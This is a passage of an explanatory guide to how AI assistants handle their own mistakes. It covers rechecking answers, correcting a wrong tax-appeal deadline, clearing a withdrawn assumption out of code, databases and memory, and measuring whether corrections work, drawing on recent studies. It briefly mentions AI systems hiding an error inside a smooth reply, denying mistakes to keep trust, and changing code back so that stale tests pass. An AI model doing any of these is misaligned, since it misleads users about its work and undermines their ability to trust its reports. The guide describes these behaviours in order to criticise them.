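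If the recheck doesn't settle the matter, the assistant should say what would. It may have blamed a program's crash on a shortage of memory, and the user may reply only that this can't be right. Switching to another explanation would be as unfounded as insisting on the first. A better reply would be:

> Memory may not be causing the crash. I suggested it because the program crashes while loading a large file, but a damaged file could cause the same crash. You could check how much memory is free just before it fails. If there's plenty, I was wrong, and we should test the file next.

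This lowers the assistant's confidence to match the evidence and gives the user a way to find the answer. If a mistake could be dangerous, as with a medicine's dose, the assistant should also advise the user not to act on either answer until a pharmacist or another reliable source has confirmed which is right.

The assistant should change its answer when it can name what was wrong with the old one, not just because the user seems certain. For example, if it blamed a memory shortage and the log shows that 70% of the memory was free, it should withdraw that explanation. The reason for the change should also support the new answer. Free memory doesn't show that the file is damaged, so the assistant shouldn't present that explanation as established.

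If the user repeats the same objection, the assistant doesn't need to review its answer again, because each new review risks replacing a right answer with a wrong one. If that risk were 15% each time, as in the invented example, and independent between reviews, the assistant would have only a 61% chance of keeping a right answer through three reviews. It can instead point to the check it has already made and offer to look again if the user finds something new.

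## Telling the user about the assistant's own error

If the recheck shows that the answer was wrong, the assistant has to tell the user, who may already have acted on it. Suppose a user wants to appeal a property tax valuation. The tax office's letter is dated 3 March and arrived on 10 March, and the user has 30 days to appeal. The assistant counted from the day the letter arrived and gave the deadline as 9 April. On 23 March, while helping with the appeal form, it rereads the letter and finds that the 30 days run from the printed date, so the deadline is actually 2 April.

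By then the user has booked a valuer for 6 April, asked the sister who co-owns the house to sign the form on 7 April, and set a reminder to file it on 8 April. The user hasn't objected to anything, and if the assistant says nothing, the appeal will arrive six days late.

### Why users don't notice

People are poor at noticing an assistant's errors without help, even when it makes several in a row. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science and probability, and then discuss five of them with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people then switched to its answer. "Feedback" means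 they learned the right answer after each discussion.

| Last question | Feedback | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had confidently answered correctly (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they had confidently answered correctly (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

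The last row is the most worrying. These people had been about 95% sure of a right answer, and the AI had already argued for four wrong ones, yet it still persuaded 48% of them to change their answer. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, since each group had only about 50 people, but there is no sign that the earlier errors made people more careful.

People did resist some errors. During the first four discussions of the third experiment, participants without feedback gave way in 81% of disagreements when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong. But rejecting a wrong answer didn't make them trust the AI less the next time. A fourth experiment, which also used human advisers, suggests that people trust an AI from the start. In their first disagreement, 83% of participants gave way to the AI and 50% to a human.

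These figures probably overstate how often an ordinary mistake would persuade people, because the AI had instructions to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as it could and participants lost nothing by being wrong. The results show that people need someone to tell them about the errors. But the feedback came from the experiment's software, so the results don't show whether an AI's own admission would have the same effect.

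A general warning is no substitute for telling the user about a specific error. Jones and colleagues had told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. In another experiment, 477 people used a health chatbot that gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that a small warning icon did not reduce their trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. When checking was optional, nearly half did so, which is a high rate for an optional feature but leaves more than half of users with the false answer.

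The users who trust an assistant most may be the least likely to catch its mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people with more trust in chatbots did better when a chatbot's answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Being misled doesn't necessarily reduce that trust. Costello and colleagues found that people's trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale after an AI argued for a conspiracy theory, slightly more than after it argued against one.

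### Who should deliver the correction

A developer could have the assistant correct itself, or use a separate fact-checking system or a web page. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested these options on 120 people recruited online. Each participant chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favorite food. During a conversation about health, Drew made a false claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed the claim, then made more small talk. Then either Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim.

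The table shows the average fall in belief and the average ratings of Drew afterwards, all on seven-point scales.

| Who corrected the claim | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Belief fell by similar amounts in all three groups, but people trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself. Several people in that group took the correction as a sign of honesty. In the other groups, some participants turned against Drew's friendliness, and one suspected it had been a cover for lying.

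Sen and Lee overstate the evidence for their conclusions that all three corrections worked equally well and that only self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged. The differences in belief were not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the effects were equal. Given how much people's answers varied, Drew's correction could plausibly have lowered belief by up to 1.1 points less than Dr. Kerry's, or by up to 0.7 points more. If it was 1.1 points less, self-correction would have been about a third less effective.

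The groups were also smaller than they would have been with the headline total of 120 people. The main tests have 2 and 99 degrees of freedom, so they included only 102. The reported correlations fit groups of about 33, 33 and 36, so the losses were fairly even. With so few people, the advantage in trustworthiness is uncertain too. It was about 0.8 points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4.

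The experiment can't show whether the mistake damaged Drew's credibility, because participants rated their trust only at the end and all of them had seen the mistake. It shows only that people who saw Drew correct itself trusted it more than people who saw someone else correct the mistake. Some participants in the self-correction group said that their trust had not fully recovered. The lack of a comparison without the mistake may be why the result looks so different from that of the study of news organisations, where retracting a story lowered trust in the organisation.

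The experiment covered one mistake in a single session, so it doesn't show whether the effect of a correction fades or what happens when a chatbot has to keep correcting itself. Sen and Lee acknowledge both limits. Drew also never admitted its mistake in the groups where someone else corrected it. An assistant that admitted the error and then pointed to an expert source might do at least as well as one that only corrected itself.

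People who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew made the correction. Sen and Lee recommend that designers build rapport with users partly for this reason. This finding needs even more caution, because the correlation was 0.38 in a group of about 33 and has another possible explanation. People who had opened up to Drew may have believed its false claim more strongly to begin with, which left more room for their beliefs to change. Rapport would then have contributed to the false belief as well as to its correction.

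Still, self-correction is the sensible default. It didn't detectably reduce belief change here, and in Walter and Tukachinsky's pooled results, corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim. It also reaches the user in the same place as the mistake. The user with the tax appeal will read the assistant's next reply, but is unlikely to visit a page of known errors on the developer's website.

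### Undoing a belief that an AI created

Costello and colleagues tested whether people could recover from a whole conversation of false claims, rather than the single false sentence Sen and Lee's participants had heard. After a model had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants went through a two-step correction. They first read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood this. A fresh copy of a model then received the full conversation and rebutted each false claim in it.

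The table shows changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row is for people whom the researchers randomly assigned to a conversation against the theory instead.

| Change in belief | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| After the AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the correction | –19.2 | –15.4 |
| From start to finish | –5.8 | –3.2 |
| In people who heard only the case against the theory | –12.1 | –12.9 |

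(The first two rows don't add up exactly to the third because the researchers adjusted the first row for people's starting beliefs.)

The correction more than reversed the effect of the false claims. One participant was 49% sure at the start that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior, 99% sure after talking to the AI, and 10% sure after the correction. The correction worked much better than the warehouse fire experiments would suggest, since a plain retraction changed almost nothing in them.

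The false claims may still have had some influence on the corrected group, even though its belief in the theory ended below where it started. The participants had been unsure of the theory, so arguments against it alone should have lowered their belief. People who heard only the case against it ended about 6 points lower than the corrected group in the first experiment and about 10 points lower in the second. Some of that gap may be continued influence, and some may arise because the correction dealt with particular false claims, while the other group heard arguments against the theory as a whole.

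The setting also favored the correction. People rated their belief again straight afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether the correction's effect lasted. They had just read that the AI had probably misled them, which gave them a reason to discard everything it had told them and perhaps hinted at the answer the researchers expected. A user whose assistant has miscounted some days has no such reason to reject the rest of its advice. Everyone got both the disclosure and the rebuttal, so the experiments can't separate their effects.

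An assistant can most usefully copy the rebuttal, in which the correcting model worked from the transcript and answered what the first one had actually said. An assistant that has built several statements on one mistake should go back through the conversation and withdraw each of them. This needn't undo the parts that were right. In a later experiment, after people had heard the case against a theory, a model corrected the false claims in that conversation, and their belief in the theory stayed lower.

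### Apologies and explanations

Most research on how machines should admit mistakes measures trust or preference, and much of it concerns robots. It is useful for choosing the tone of a correction but is a poor guide to whether the user ends up with the right answer.

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people short exchanges between a chatbot and a fictional user named Alice. The chatbot suggested stereotyped careers to her, cited an article that didn't exist, or gave a reservation time that seemed to be in the wrong time zone. Participants chose between pairs of apologies, each followed by the same fix. One kind of apology was a bare "I'm sorry", another dwelt on Alice's feelings, and a third explained how the mistake had happened.

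People generally preferred the explanation, but they favored the apology about feelings when the chatbot had been biased and had no clear favorite for the invented article. A wrong deadline is most like the wrong reservation time, so a short explanation suits it better than sympathy. But Alice had noticed every mistake herself, and Ashktorab and colleagues deliberately left out mistakes that a user would be unlikely to detect, so the study can't show how people react when an assistant raises the error first. Ashktorab and colleagues also summarise earlier work in which people saw a robot as more capable if it followed its apology with a plan to put things right.

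People's preferences can even work against them. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a tiny model on a device such as a smartwatch writes the first few words of a reply and a much larger model finishes it. When the opening words were wrong, the larger model could write "Correction:" and fix them, steer smoothly towards the right answer, or joke about the mistake. When fifteen people ranked the three approaches, the smooth recovery came first and the open correction last.

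A correction too smooth to notice may be harmless when the user saw the false start only a second ago. But the tax user has been relying on 9 April for days, and if they missed the correction, they wouldn't know to move the valuer's appointment. Cheng and colleagues themselves recommend correcting errors openly when the stakes are high.

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people decided whether to let a robot make deliveries by itself. After a failure, long explanations were the best way to restore trust, but denial was the best way to avoid losing it. A developer who chose the response that kept trust highest might end up with an assistant that denies its mistakes. The better aim is for users to trust the assistant about as much as it deserves. An honest correction may reduce trust, and after a serious error it probably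 should.

An apology also doesn't show that anything has changed. *From Apology to Action* (2026) had language models apologize to each other, and offer compensation, in a game where each could cooperate or not. Friendly wording was not reliably followed by better behavior. In two of the published exchanges, a Mistral model wrote the same sentence of regret, once with a payment of 3 and once with no payment.

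An assistant's explanation of its mistake has to be true. In the tax case, the assistant can see from the conversation that it counted from 10 March. If it had given a wrong date without showing its working, any explanation would be a guess, and it should say that it doesn't know why it got the date wrong.

### When the errors keep coming

The more often an assistant fails, the less its words help to restore trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a review of research on robots, notes this effect for apologies, explanations and promises. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the usual responses, including denial, fully restored trust after repeated failures. The robot may have failed again before trust had time to recover.

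Promises are riskier because a broken promise damages trust more than the simpler responses do. "This won't happen again" is a poor promise for a language model, because the model can make the same kind of mistake in its next reply and may have no record of the promise in a new conversation. It can instead report what it has already done, for example that it has checked every other date in the appeal against the letter.

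People also become less willing to hand over work. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found this after as few as two errors in tasks modelled on construction work. The robot's apologies improved people's view of its communication more than their view of its competence. The paper recommends that after an error the robot check its work, ask a person to confirm, or switch to a safer method.

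An assistant can do much the same. If it has now given the tax user two wrong dates, it should list the other dates it has supplied and ask the user to check them against the letter before relying on them. In doing so, it admits that its own checking has not been good enough and helps the user more than another apology would.

### When a person passes the answer on

Sometimes a professional passes the assistant's answer on to the user. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studied who gets the blame and the credit when a human adviser and an AI work together. The 157 participants played students planning their courses through a simulated chat with an adviser. For some, the adviser missed that a course was invalid. The adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or received an automatic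 alert from the AI. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

Participants who saw a mistake rated the adviser as less expert, less honest and less caring, and were less willing to use the adviser again. The AI gained no trust by catching the mistake. Participants seem to have held the adviser responsible for the advice, but Kim and colleagues inferred this from the trust ratings rather than asking about blame directly. The AI was right every time it stepped in, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the AI made the mistake.

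The advisers who found the mistake themselves also lost trust. On average they lost slightly more than those whom the AI corrected, though the difference was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues compared them with advisers who made no mistake, a comparison missing from the study of Drew. Correcting oneself may look better than being corrected by someone else, at least for a chatbot, but the error still reduces trust.

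Suppose the tax user had got the wrong deadline from an accountant who had asked the assistant. The client would probably blame the accountant, even though the assistant had miscounted. The assistant should therefore correct the date promptly and tell the accountant clearly that the mistake was its own. It could also offer a short message for the accountant to send, giving the right date and the changes the client needs to make.

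### Correcting the deadline

Back on 23 March, the user has just asked what to write in section 3 of the appeal form. The assistant could slip the right date into its answer:

> In Section 3, you explain why the valuation is too high. Recent sale prices of similar houses nearby are the strongest evidence, and photos of any damage can help. Appeals are due by 2 April, so it's a good idea to start collecting these soon. Would you like me to draft the section?

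The reply never says that the earlier date was wrong, although every sentence in it is true and it gives the right date. A user who is thinking about section 3 could easily miss the new date, or notice two different dates and not know which to believe.

An assistant can also hide the correction behind an apology:

> I'm so sorry! I've made a serious mistake, and I take full responsibility. I know how stressful a tax appeal can be, and you deserved much better from me. The deadline is actually 2 April. I completely understand if you're frustrated, and I promise to be far more careful from now on. Thank you so much for your patience!

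The user will at least realise that something has gone wrong. But only one sentence in six gives the new date, and none mentions the valuer, the sister or the reminder. The user has to work out the consequences alone, after reading at length about the assistant's regret and a promise it may not keep.

A good correction is plainer:

> I gave you the wrong deadline for your appeal. It's 2 April, not 9 April. I counted the 30 days from when the letter reached you, but they run from the date printed on it, 3 March. You can check this in the letter. The valuer's visit on 6 April is too late, so I suggest calling today to ask for a date before 2 April. Your sister also needs to sign before then, and you'll need to move your 8 April reminder earlier. If the valuer can't come in time, you could ask the tax office whether you can file the form now and send the valuation later. I'm sorry for the extra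 work.

The answer about section 3 can follow. It has to wait because a user who gets what they asked for may stop reading.

The correction has the same parts as any other, but it must also address what the user has done since the error. Giving both dates helps the user recognise the old one in a calendar or in a message to the sister. With the explanation, the user can check the count and see that any other date the assistant worked out from the letter's arrival may also be wrong.

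The second paragraph does the most to save the appeal. The user relied on the old date to schedule everything else, but none of those arrangements contains the wrong date. The calendar shows a valuer on 6 April and a signature on 7 April, and both look reasonable even to someone who has just accepted that the deadline has changed.

The assistant can list these arrangements only because the user mentioned them. If it doesn't know what the user has planned, it should ask, "Have you arranged anything around 9 April?" It should also ask whether the user has given the date to anyone else, since the sister won't see the correction.

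If the assistant discovers the mistake on 5 April, it has to begin the correction by saying that the deadline has passed. The next useful step is to call the tax office, ask whether it accepts late appeals, and explain what happened. The assistant shouldn't suggest that a few days probably won't matter unless it has found a rule that allows the delay.

The assistant should openly correct a mistake if the user may have acted on it, may still act on it, or may have passed it on to someone else. If the assistant misspelled the valuer's name in a reply that the user has finished with, it can just use the right spelling from now on. A user who gets a formal correction for every typing error may start to skim them and miss the one about the deadline.

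## Removing the error from later work

After the tax user learned the right deadline, their calendar still contained a valuer's visit that made sense only under the old one. Similarly, an assistant may accept a correction and then write code, plans or summaries that still depend on the mistake. These traces of a withdrawn assumption are called contamination.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to import invoices from a spreadsheet with dates such as 03/04/2026. The assistant assumes that the month comes first and reads this as 4 March. It writes a date parser and tests for it, then imports the invoices into a database. The user explains that the day comes first, so the invoice is from 3 April. The assistant agrees and changes the parser, but the tests still check for 4 March and the invoice is still stored in the database with that date.

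This happens partly because a language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, which still contains the old answer alongside the correction unless something removes it. The month-first assumption has also spread to places that don't mention it. The database entry "4 March 2026" looks like any other date, so a search for "month-first" would not find it.

### How much of the old assumption survives

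In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied contamination in short conversations about writing, planning and coding. Each began with an ambiguous request that a later message clarified. In one illustration, a user wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failed launch. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the reassuring tone it had chosen for the board.

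The main set had 290 tasks, and the whole study included 7,160 trials with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers tested whether order mattered by giving the models equivalent information in different arrangements. The table shows how often the final answer did what the user wanted.

| Version of the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
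| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Both models did worst when the clarification came after the ambiguous request. This doesn't prove that an old assumption caused the failures, because prompt order can affect models for other reasons. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that contamination didn't follow the same pattern as success for every model.

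The differences between types of task are more informative. The first two columns below come from conversations that began with the ambiguous request, and the last two come from a separate experiment on how models respond to a correction.

| Task | Success | Contamination score | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 | 96.4% | 93.3% |
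| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 | 93.5% | 86.4% |

The contamination score is an average rating that can exceed 1, so 0.256 doesn't mean a quarter of the programs contained traces. Still, the coding score was about twice the writing score. In writing, models often revised the text without mentioning the correction, while in coding they more often mentioned it without revising the program. An assistant's "You're right, I'll fix that" is therefore weak evidence that it has fixed the code.

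A likely explanation is that an early assumption in a program affects its data formats, its interfaces and the order of its steps, whereas a writer can often change the tone of one paragraph without changing the next. But the coding tasks may also have been harder in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the replies, including its own, and a grader could easily miss an assumption hidden in a program's structure. Repeating the comparison with other models and human graders would make it more convincing.

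### Newer models and explicit changes

Earlier research had shown that a bad start can harm the rest of a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, given either in one message or in pieces over several messages. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% when the tasks came in pieces. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but their results were much less consistent. The models tended to guess missing details, offer a finished solution too early and then rely on it too heavily.

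The simulated users in that study only added information. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), simulated users also changed details they had already given or switched to a related task. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on three sets of problems.

| What happened in the conversation | School mathematics | Database queries | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
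| User gave the whole task at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| User changed details twice | 97.0% | 77.0% | 90.0% |
| User switched tasks twice | 87.5% | 65.0% | 82.0% |

With 50 to 200 problems in each set, the small differences between the first two rows could be chance. A capable model can therefore probably handle a plain "day-first, not month-first" if the user needs only one final answer. Switching tasks lowered accuracy more in mathematics and database queries. When the researchers restated at each turn everything the user currently wanted, GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%. An assistant can similarly restate the current requirements before it resumes work.

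These tests scored only the final answer. If an assistant corrected the parser but left the wrong dates in the database, a test of the parser alone would still pass.

### Rebuilding instead of patching

Lin and colleagues tested a rollback, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the contamination score fell from 0.100 to zero. These percentages would fit 7 and 11 successes out of 40, so the gain in success could easily be due to chance.

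They also compared four ways of handling an ambiguous request. In one, the two-phase policy, the assistant first resolved the uncertainty and then wrote a new answer from the clarified request.

| Policy | Committed to a wrong reading | Contamination score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Two phases | 0% | 0 |

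Asking first prevented wrong commitments but still left some contamination, which suggests that rebuilding helps beyond what asking achieves. However, the percentages are consistent with groups of only 10 or 11 trials, and Lin and colleagues treat both experiments as checks on their explanation rather than as proof of a remedy. The case for rebuilding the affected part of a program rests as much on common sense as on these numbers.

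Rebuilding is easier if the model no longer reads its old answer. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined real conversations and found that errors can spread when models read their own earlier replies. Replacing those replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often preserved the quality of the next answer. A developer could leave a withdrawn answer out of the model's context if the later work needs nothing else from that answer.

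### Finding the turn that went wrong

The invoice user said exactly what was wrong, but users often say only that a result isn't what they wanted. The assistant then has to work out which of its earlier interpretations caused the problem. Starting again removes the faulty interpretation, but also everything the assistant had understood correctly.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method called Loci for finding the faulty reading. Loci lists what the user might want and records which of these possibilities each reading rules out. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci estimates how probable each remaining possibility is, giving more weight to those that conflict with fewer readings. A reading's suspicion score is the total probability of the possibilities it rules out.

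Suppose a user asks an assistant for a flight leaving no earlier than 6 p.m., but the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", along with a price limit. After the user rejects the proposed flight, Loci might assign a 70% probability to flights that conflict only with the recorded time, 20% to flights that conflict only with the price limit, and 10% to flights that conflict with both. The recorded time then scores 80% (70% + 10%) and the price limit 30% (20% + 10%). The scores can add up to more than 100% because both readings may be wrong. Loci discards a reading with a high score, asks the user about one with a middling score, and otherwise carries on.

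The main test was a game of twenty questions in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, wrote its own questions and misread some of the answers. After a wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 further exchanges to reach the right answer, compared with 20.2 for the next best method and 41.8 for starting again. Depending on the subject, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer exchanges than its strongest competitor.

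Recovery also took longer when Llama itself chose which readings to check than it did with Loci, which reduced the number of exchanges by 41.1%. The misunderstandings that caused the failure may also have affected the model's diagnosis, which is a reason to have separate software, or at least a fresh copy of the model, look for the faulty turn.

Starting again worked much better in conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel. It took 3.2 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for Loci, and discarding the suspect readings without checking them took fewer than either. This is probably because an assistant can recover a forgotten price range with a single question. An assistant should therefore discard doubtful readings more readily when it can easily ask again.

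Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want, and it assumes that the user doesn't change their mind. A coding assistant rarely has such a list, but it can still choose, as Loci does, whether to keep, check or discard an interpretation of what the user wants.

### When the fact returns but the decisions don't

A developer can also correct the model itself, rather than the conversation, by retraining it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then retrained them on the true ones. They checked whether the models preferred the right capital when asked directly and could use it in a game.

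In the game, eight cards each named a city, and one of the cities was the capital of a given country. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital was among four of the cities. A rule then picked the card that best matched the answers, and it would still pick the right card if one answer was wrong. The rule never changed, so the choice could change only if the model's answers did.

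After retraining, the models preferred the right capital in 96.4% to 100% of the direct comparisons. But in the game, their answers led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that received the same retraining but had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4%.

This result comes from three runs of one model, in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the false statements appeared beside the true ones, the retrained models still scored 82.7%. Some other models did badly in the game after retraining even when they had never learned the false capitals, so retraining itself can do damage. A model that relearns a fact may still be unable to use it, but its decisions often recover too.

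The result resembles continued influence in people, who can repeat a correction and still reason from the withdrawn claim. But the retrained models' answers were close to random, whereas the students in the warehouse experiment drew conclusions specifically from the paint and gas. The models chose the old false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. On 696, they preferred the right capital in every direct comparison and still ended up with a wrong card.

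Another of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments is closer to the human pattern. They trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, but police had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. The trained models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but only seven of those gave the figure 183. The models retained the causal story better than the detail, as people often do. However, nobody had corrected these models, so the experiment shows which parts of a false claim they retained but doesn't test what survives a correction.

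In an ordinary conversation, models resemble people mainly in the outcome, which is that an error can still affect later work after it has been corrected. But a developer can delete an old answer from the text a model reads, whereas a person can't delete a false claim from memory. Advice based on human memory, such as supplying a factual alternative, may therefore help a model less than removing the old answer and checking any work that relied on it.

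### Correcting saved memory and summaries

Many assistants save notes about users and projects for later conversations, so an error can return after the original conversation has ended. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested how models handle notes that later events have made out of date. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop making plans that rely on cycling.

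The best ordinary model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly identified the old fact as outdated in 92% of the simpler cases when asked directly. It took the change into account in 71% of open requests, such as planning a week's travel. When the question assumed the old fact, the model avoided accepting that assumption only 30% of the time. People show a similar gap between what they say they believe and what they rely on. However, the users had never explicitly said that the old fact was wrong, so an explicit correction should be easier to follow.

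Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that marks old notes as out of date when new information arrives. It raised the overall score of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. But the system accounted for the change in fewer than half of the open requests, so the assistant also has to check what it writes.

Checking only the statements in a draft may not be enough. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, point out that a draft can depend on an old fact without stating it, as when an assistant suggests weekend activities suited to Seattle to someone who has moved to Austin. Their system also checks the draft against each fact that has changed. It scored 73.6% on the same test, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version and 69.2% for a control with the same evidence and number of model calls. The gain is modest, but an assistant can easily copy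 the check.

Deleting a faulty note doesn't fix work the assistant has already based on it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared ways of repairing such work in 150 constructed cases involving shopping, travel and customer support. Their method traces what depended on the faulty note, keeps anything with independent support and redoes the affected steps that the answer needs. The table's third column shows how often a repaired answer went wrong again when the assistant repeated the task with its repaired memory.

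| Repair | Answer repaired | Error came back | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the notes the assistant had used | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Trace the effects and redo the necessary steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Trace the effects and redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

Redoing nearly everything took about four times as much work as the selective repair but made the error much less likely to return. An assistant can reasonably choose selective repair for a shopping list and redo nearly everything for a company's accounts. The researchers told the system which notes were faulty, so it didn't have to find the original error.

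Memory software often updates one entry without checking others that depend on it. According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), a system may cancel an old deadline but leave the meetings and team assignments arranged around it. An assistant has to find these dependent entries without discarding everything on the same subject. *TRACE* (2026) recommends searching broadly for entries that might depend on the old fact, then checking whether each one conflicts with the new evidence.

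The assistant should usually mark the old note as replaced rather than delete it. *PACMI* (2026) points out that the old record is still the right answer to a question about the past. For example, if someone later asks why an invoice from 3 April appeared in March's accounts, the old note explains it.

Summaries need particular care because they can present a guess as a fact. When Lin and colleagues replaced the conversation history with a summary, the success rate rose from 43.2% to 48.7%, but so did the contamination score, from 0.177 to 0.228. In a separate analysis, 62.5% of summaries presented an unresolved question as settled. A good summary therefore records which assumptions the user has confirmed, which the user has rejected and which are still guesses.

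### Repairing the invoice import

The assistant should first mark the "month-first" rule as invalid and write down the rule that replaces it. Then, before changing anything else, it should list what it built on the old rule, including work that doesn't mention that rule.

| What depended on the old rule | Repair |
|---|---|
| Parser | Read the day first, and reject impossible dates instead of guessing |
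| Tests | Work out the expected dates again from the user's rule |
| Invoices in the database | Import the dates again from the original spreadsheet |
| Monthly totals | Recalculate them from the repaired invoices |
| Payment reminders | Cancel those still waiting, and list those already sent |
| Project notes and summaries | Record the new rule and mark the old one as wrong |

If the assistant corrects the parser but not the tests, the tests will fail, and in a later session it may change the parser back to make them pass. It should work out the new expected dates from what the user said rather than copy them from the parser's output, which could contain another mistake.

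The stored dates are harder to check because most of them may be right. Suppose the old parser read the first number as the month unless it was above 12, as some date software does. It would have read 25/04/2026 correctly. With one invoice for each day of 2026, the parser would get 221 dates right because the day is above 12, and another 12 because the day and month are the same number. It would get the other 132 wrong, and each would look like an ordinary date.

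Importing those entries again from the original spreadsheet is safer than swapping the day and month in each one. A swap would spoil any dates that someone had already corrected by hand, and running it twice would bring the error back. Before importing, the assistant should make a backup, and it should preserve other changes to the invoices. It can leave alone a second file that writes dates as 2026-04-03, because that file never depended on the month-first rule.

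The assistant can't undo some effects of an error. The invoice from 3 April is due after 30 days, on 3 May. Because the system had stored the date as 4 March, it would have treated the invoice as due on 3 April and could have sent a reminder email the next day. Importing the date again won't unsend that email, so the user needs to know who received one.

Since the repair would overwrite business records, the assistant should ask before it starts:

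> I read your invoice dates month-first, so 3 April became 4 March. I've corrected the parser and its tests, but 132 of the 365 invoices in the database still have the wrong date. Nine customers also got payment reminders too early. I've listed them below and paused further reminders until the dates are right. I can back up the database, replace the wrong dates from your spreadsheet, then recalculate the monthly totals. Shall I go ahead?

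The assistant should also correct the project note straight away, since a new session may begin before the user replies:

> Invoice dates in the spreadsheet are day-first, so 03/04/2026 means 3 April. An earlier note wrongly described them as month-first. The parser and tests now use the right rule. The database and monthly totals still need repair, which the user hasn't yet approved.

Once the repair is finished, the assistant should update the note again. Otherwise a later session may try to repair dates that are already right.

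## Measuring whether a correction worked

Once the invoices are right, a developer may want to know whether the assistant handles such mistakes well in general. Asking users if they were satisfied isn't enough to find out, because people can be pleased with a correction and still rely on the old claim. Testing users after a correction and counting their mistakes isn't enough either, since some would have made the same mistakes without ever seeing the false claim.

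### Three groups and two tests

A good study randomly assigns people to three groups. The first never sees the false claim, the second sees it without a correction, and the third sees it and then gets the correction. The difference between the second and third groups shows how much the correction helped, and the difference between the third and first shows how much the false claim still influences people after the correction.

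A group that never saw the false claim shows how often people give answers consistent with it anyway. In Johnson and Seifert's first experiment, students who had never read about paint or gas still gave an average of 1.3 answers consistent with them. Without that group, the same number of answers from students who had read the correction would have looked like continued influence. Researchers sometimes leave this group out because they expect that nobody would think of the false claim unprompted, as Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) did when they ran the warehouse fire experiment online for *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. They did score strictly, and didn't count "a lot of flammable things" as a reference to paint or gas.

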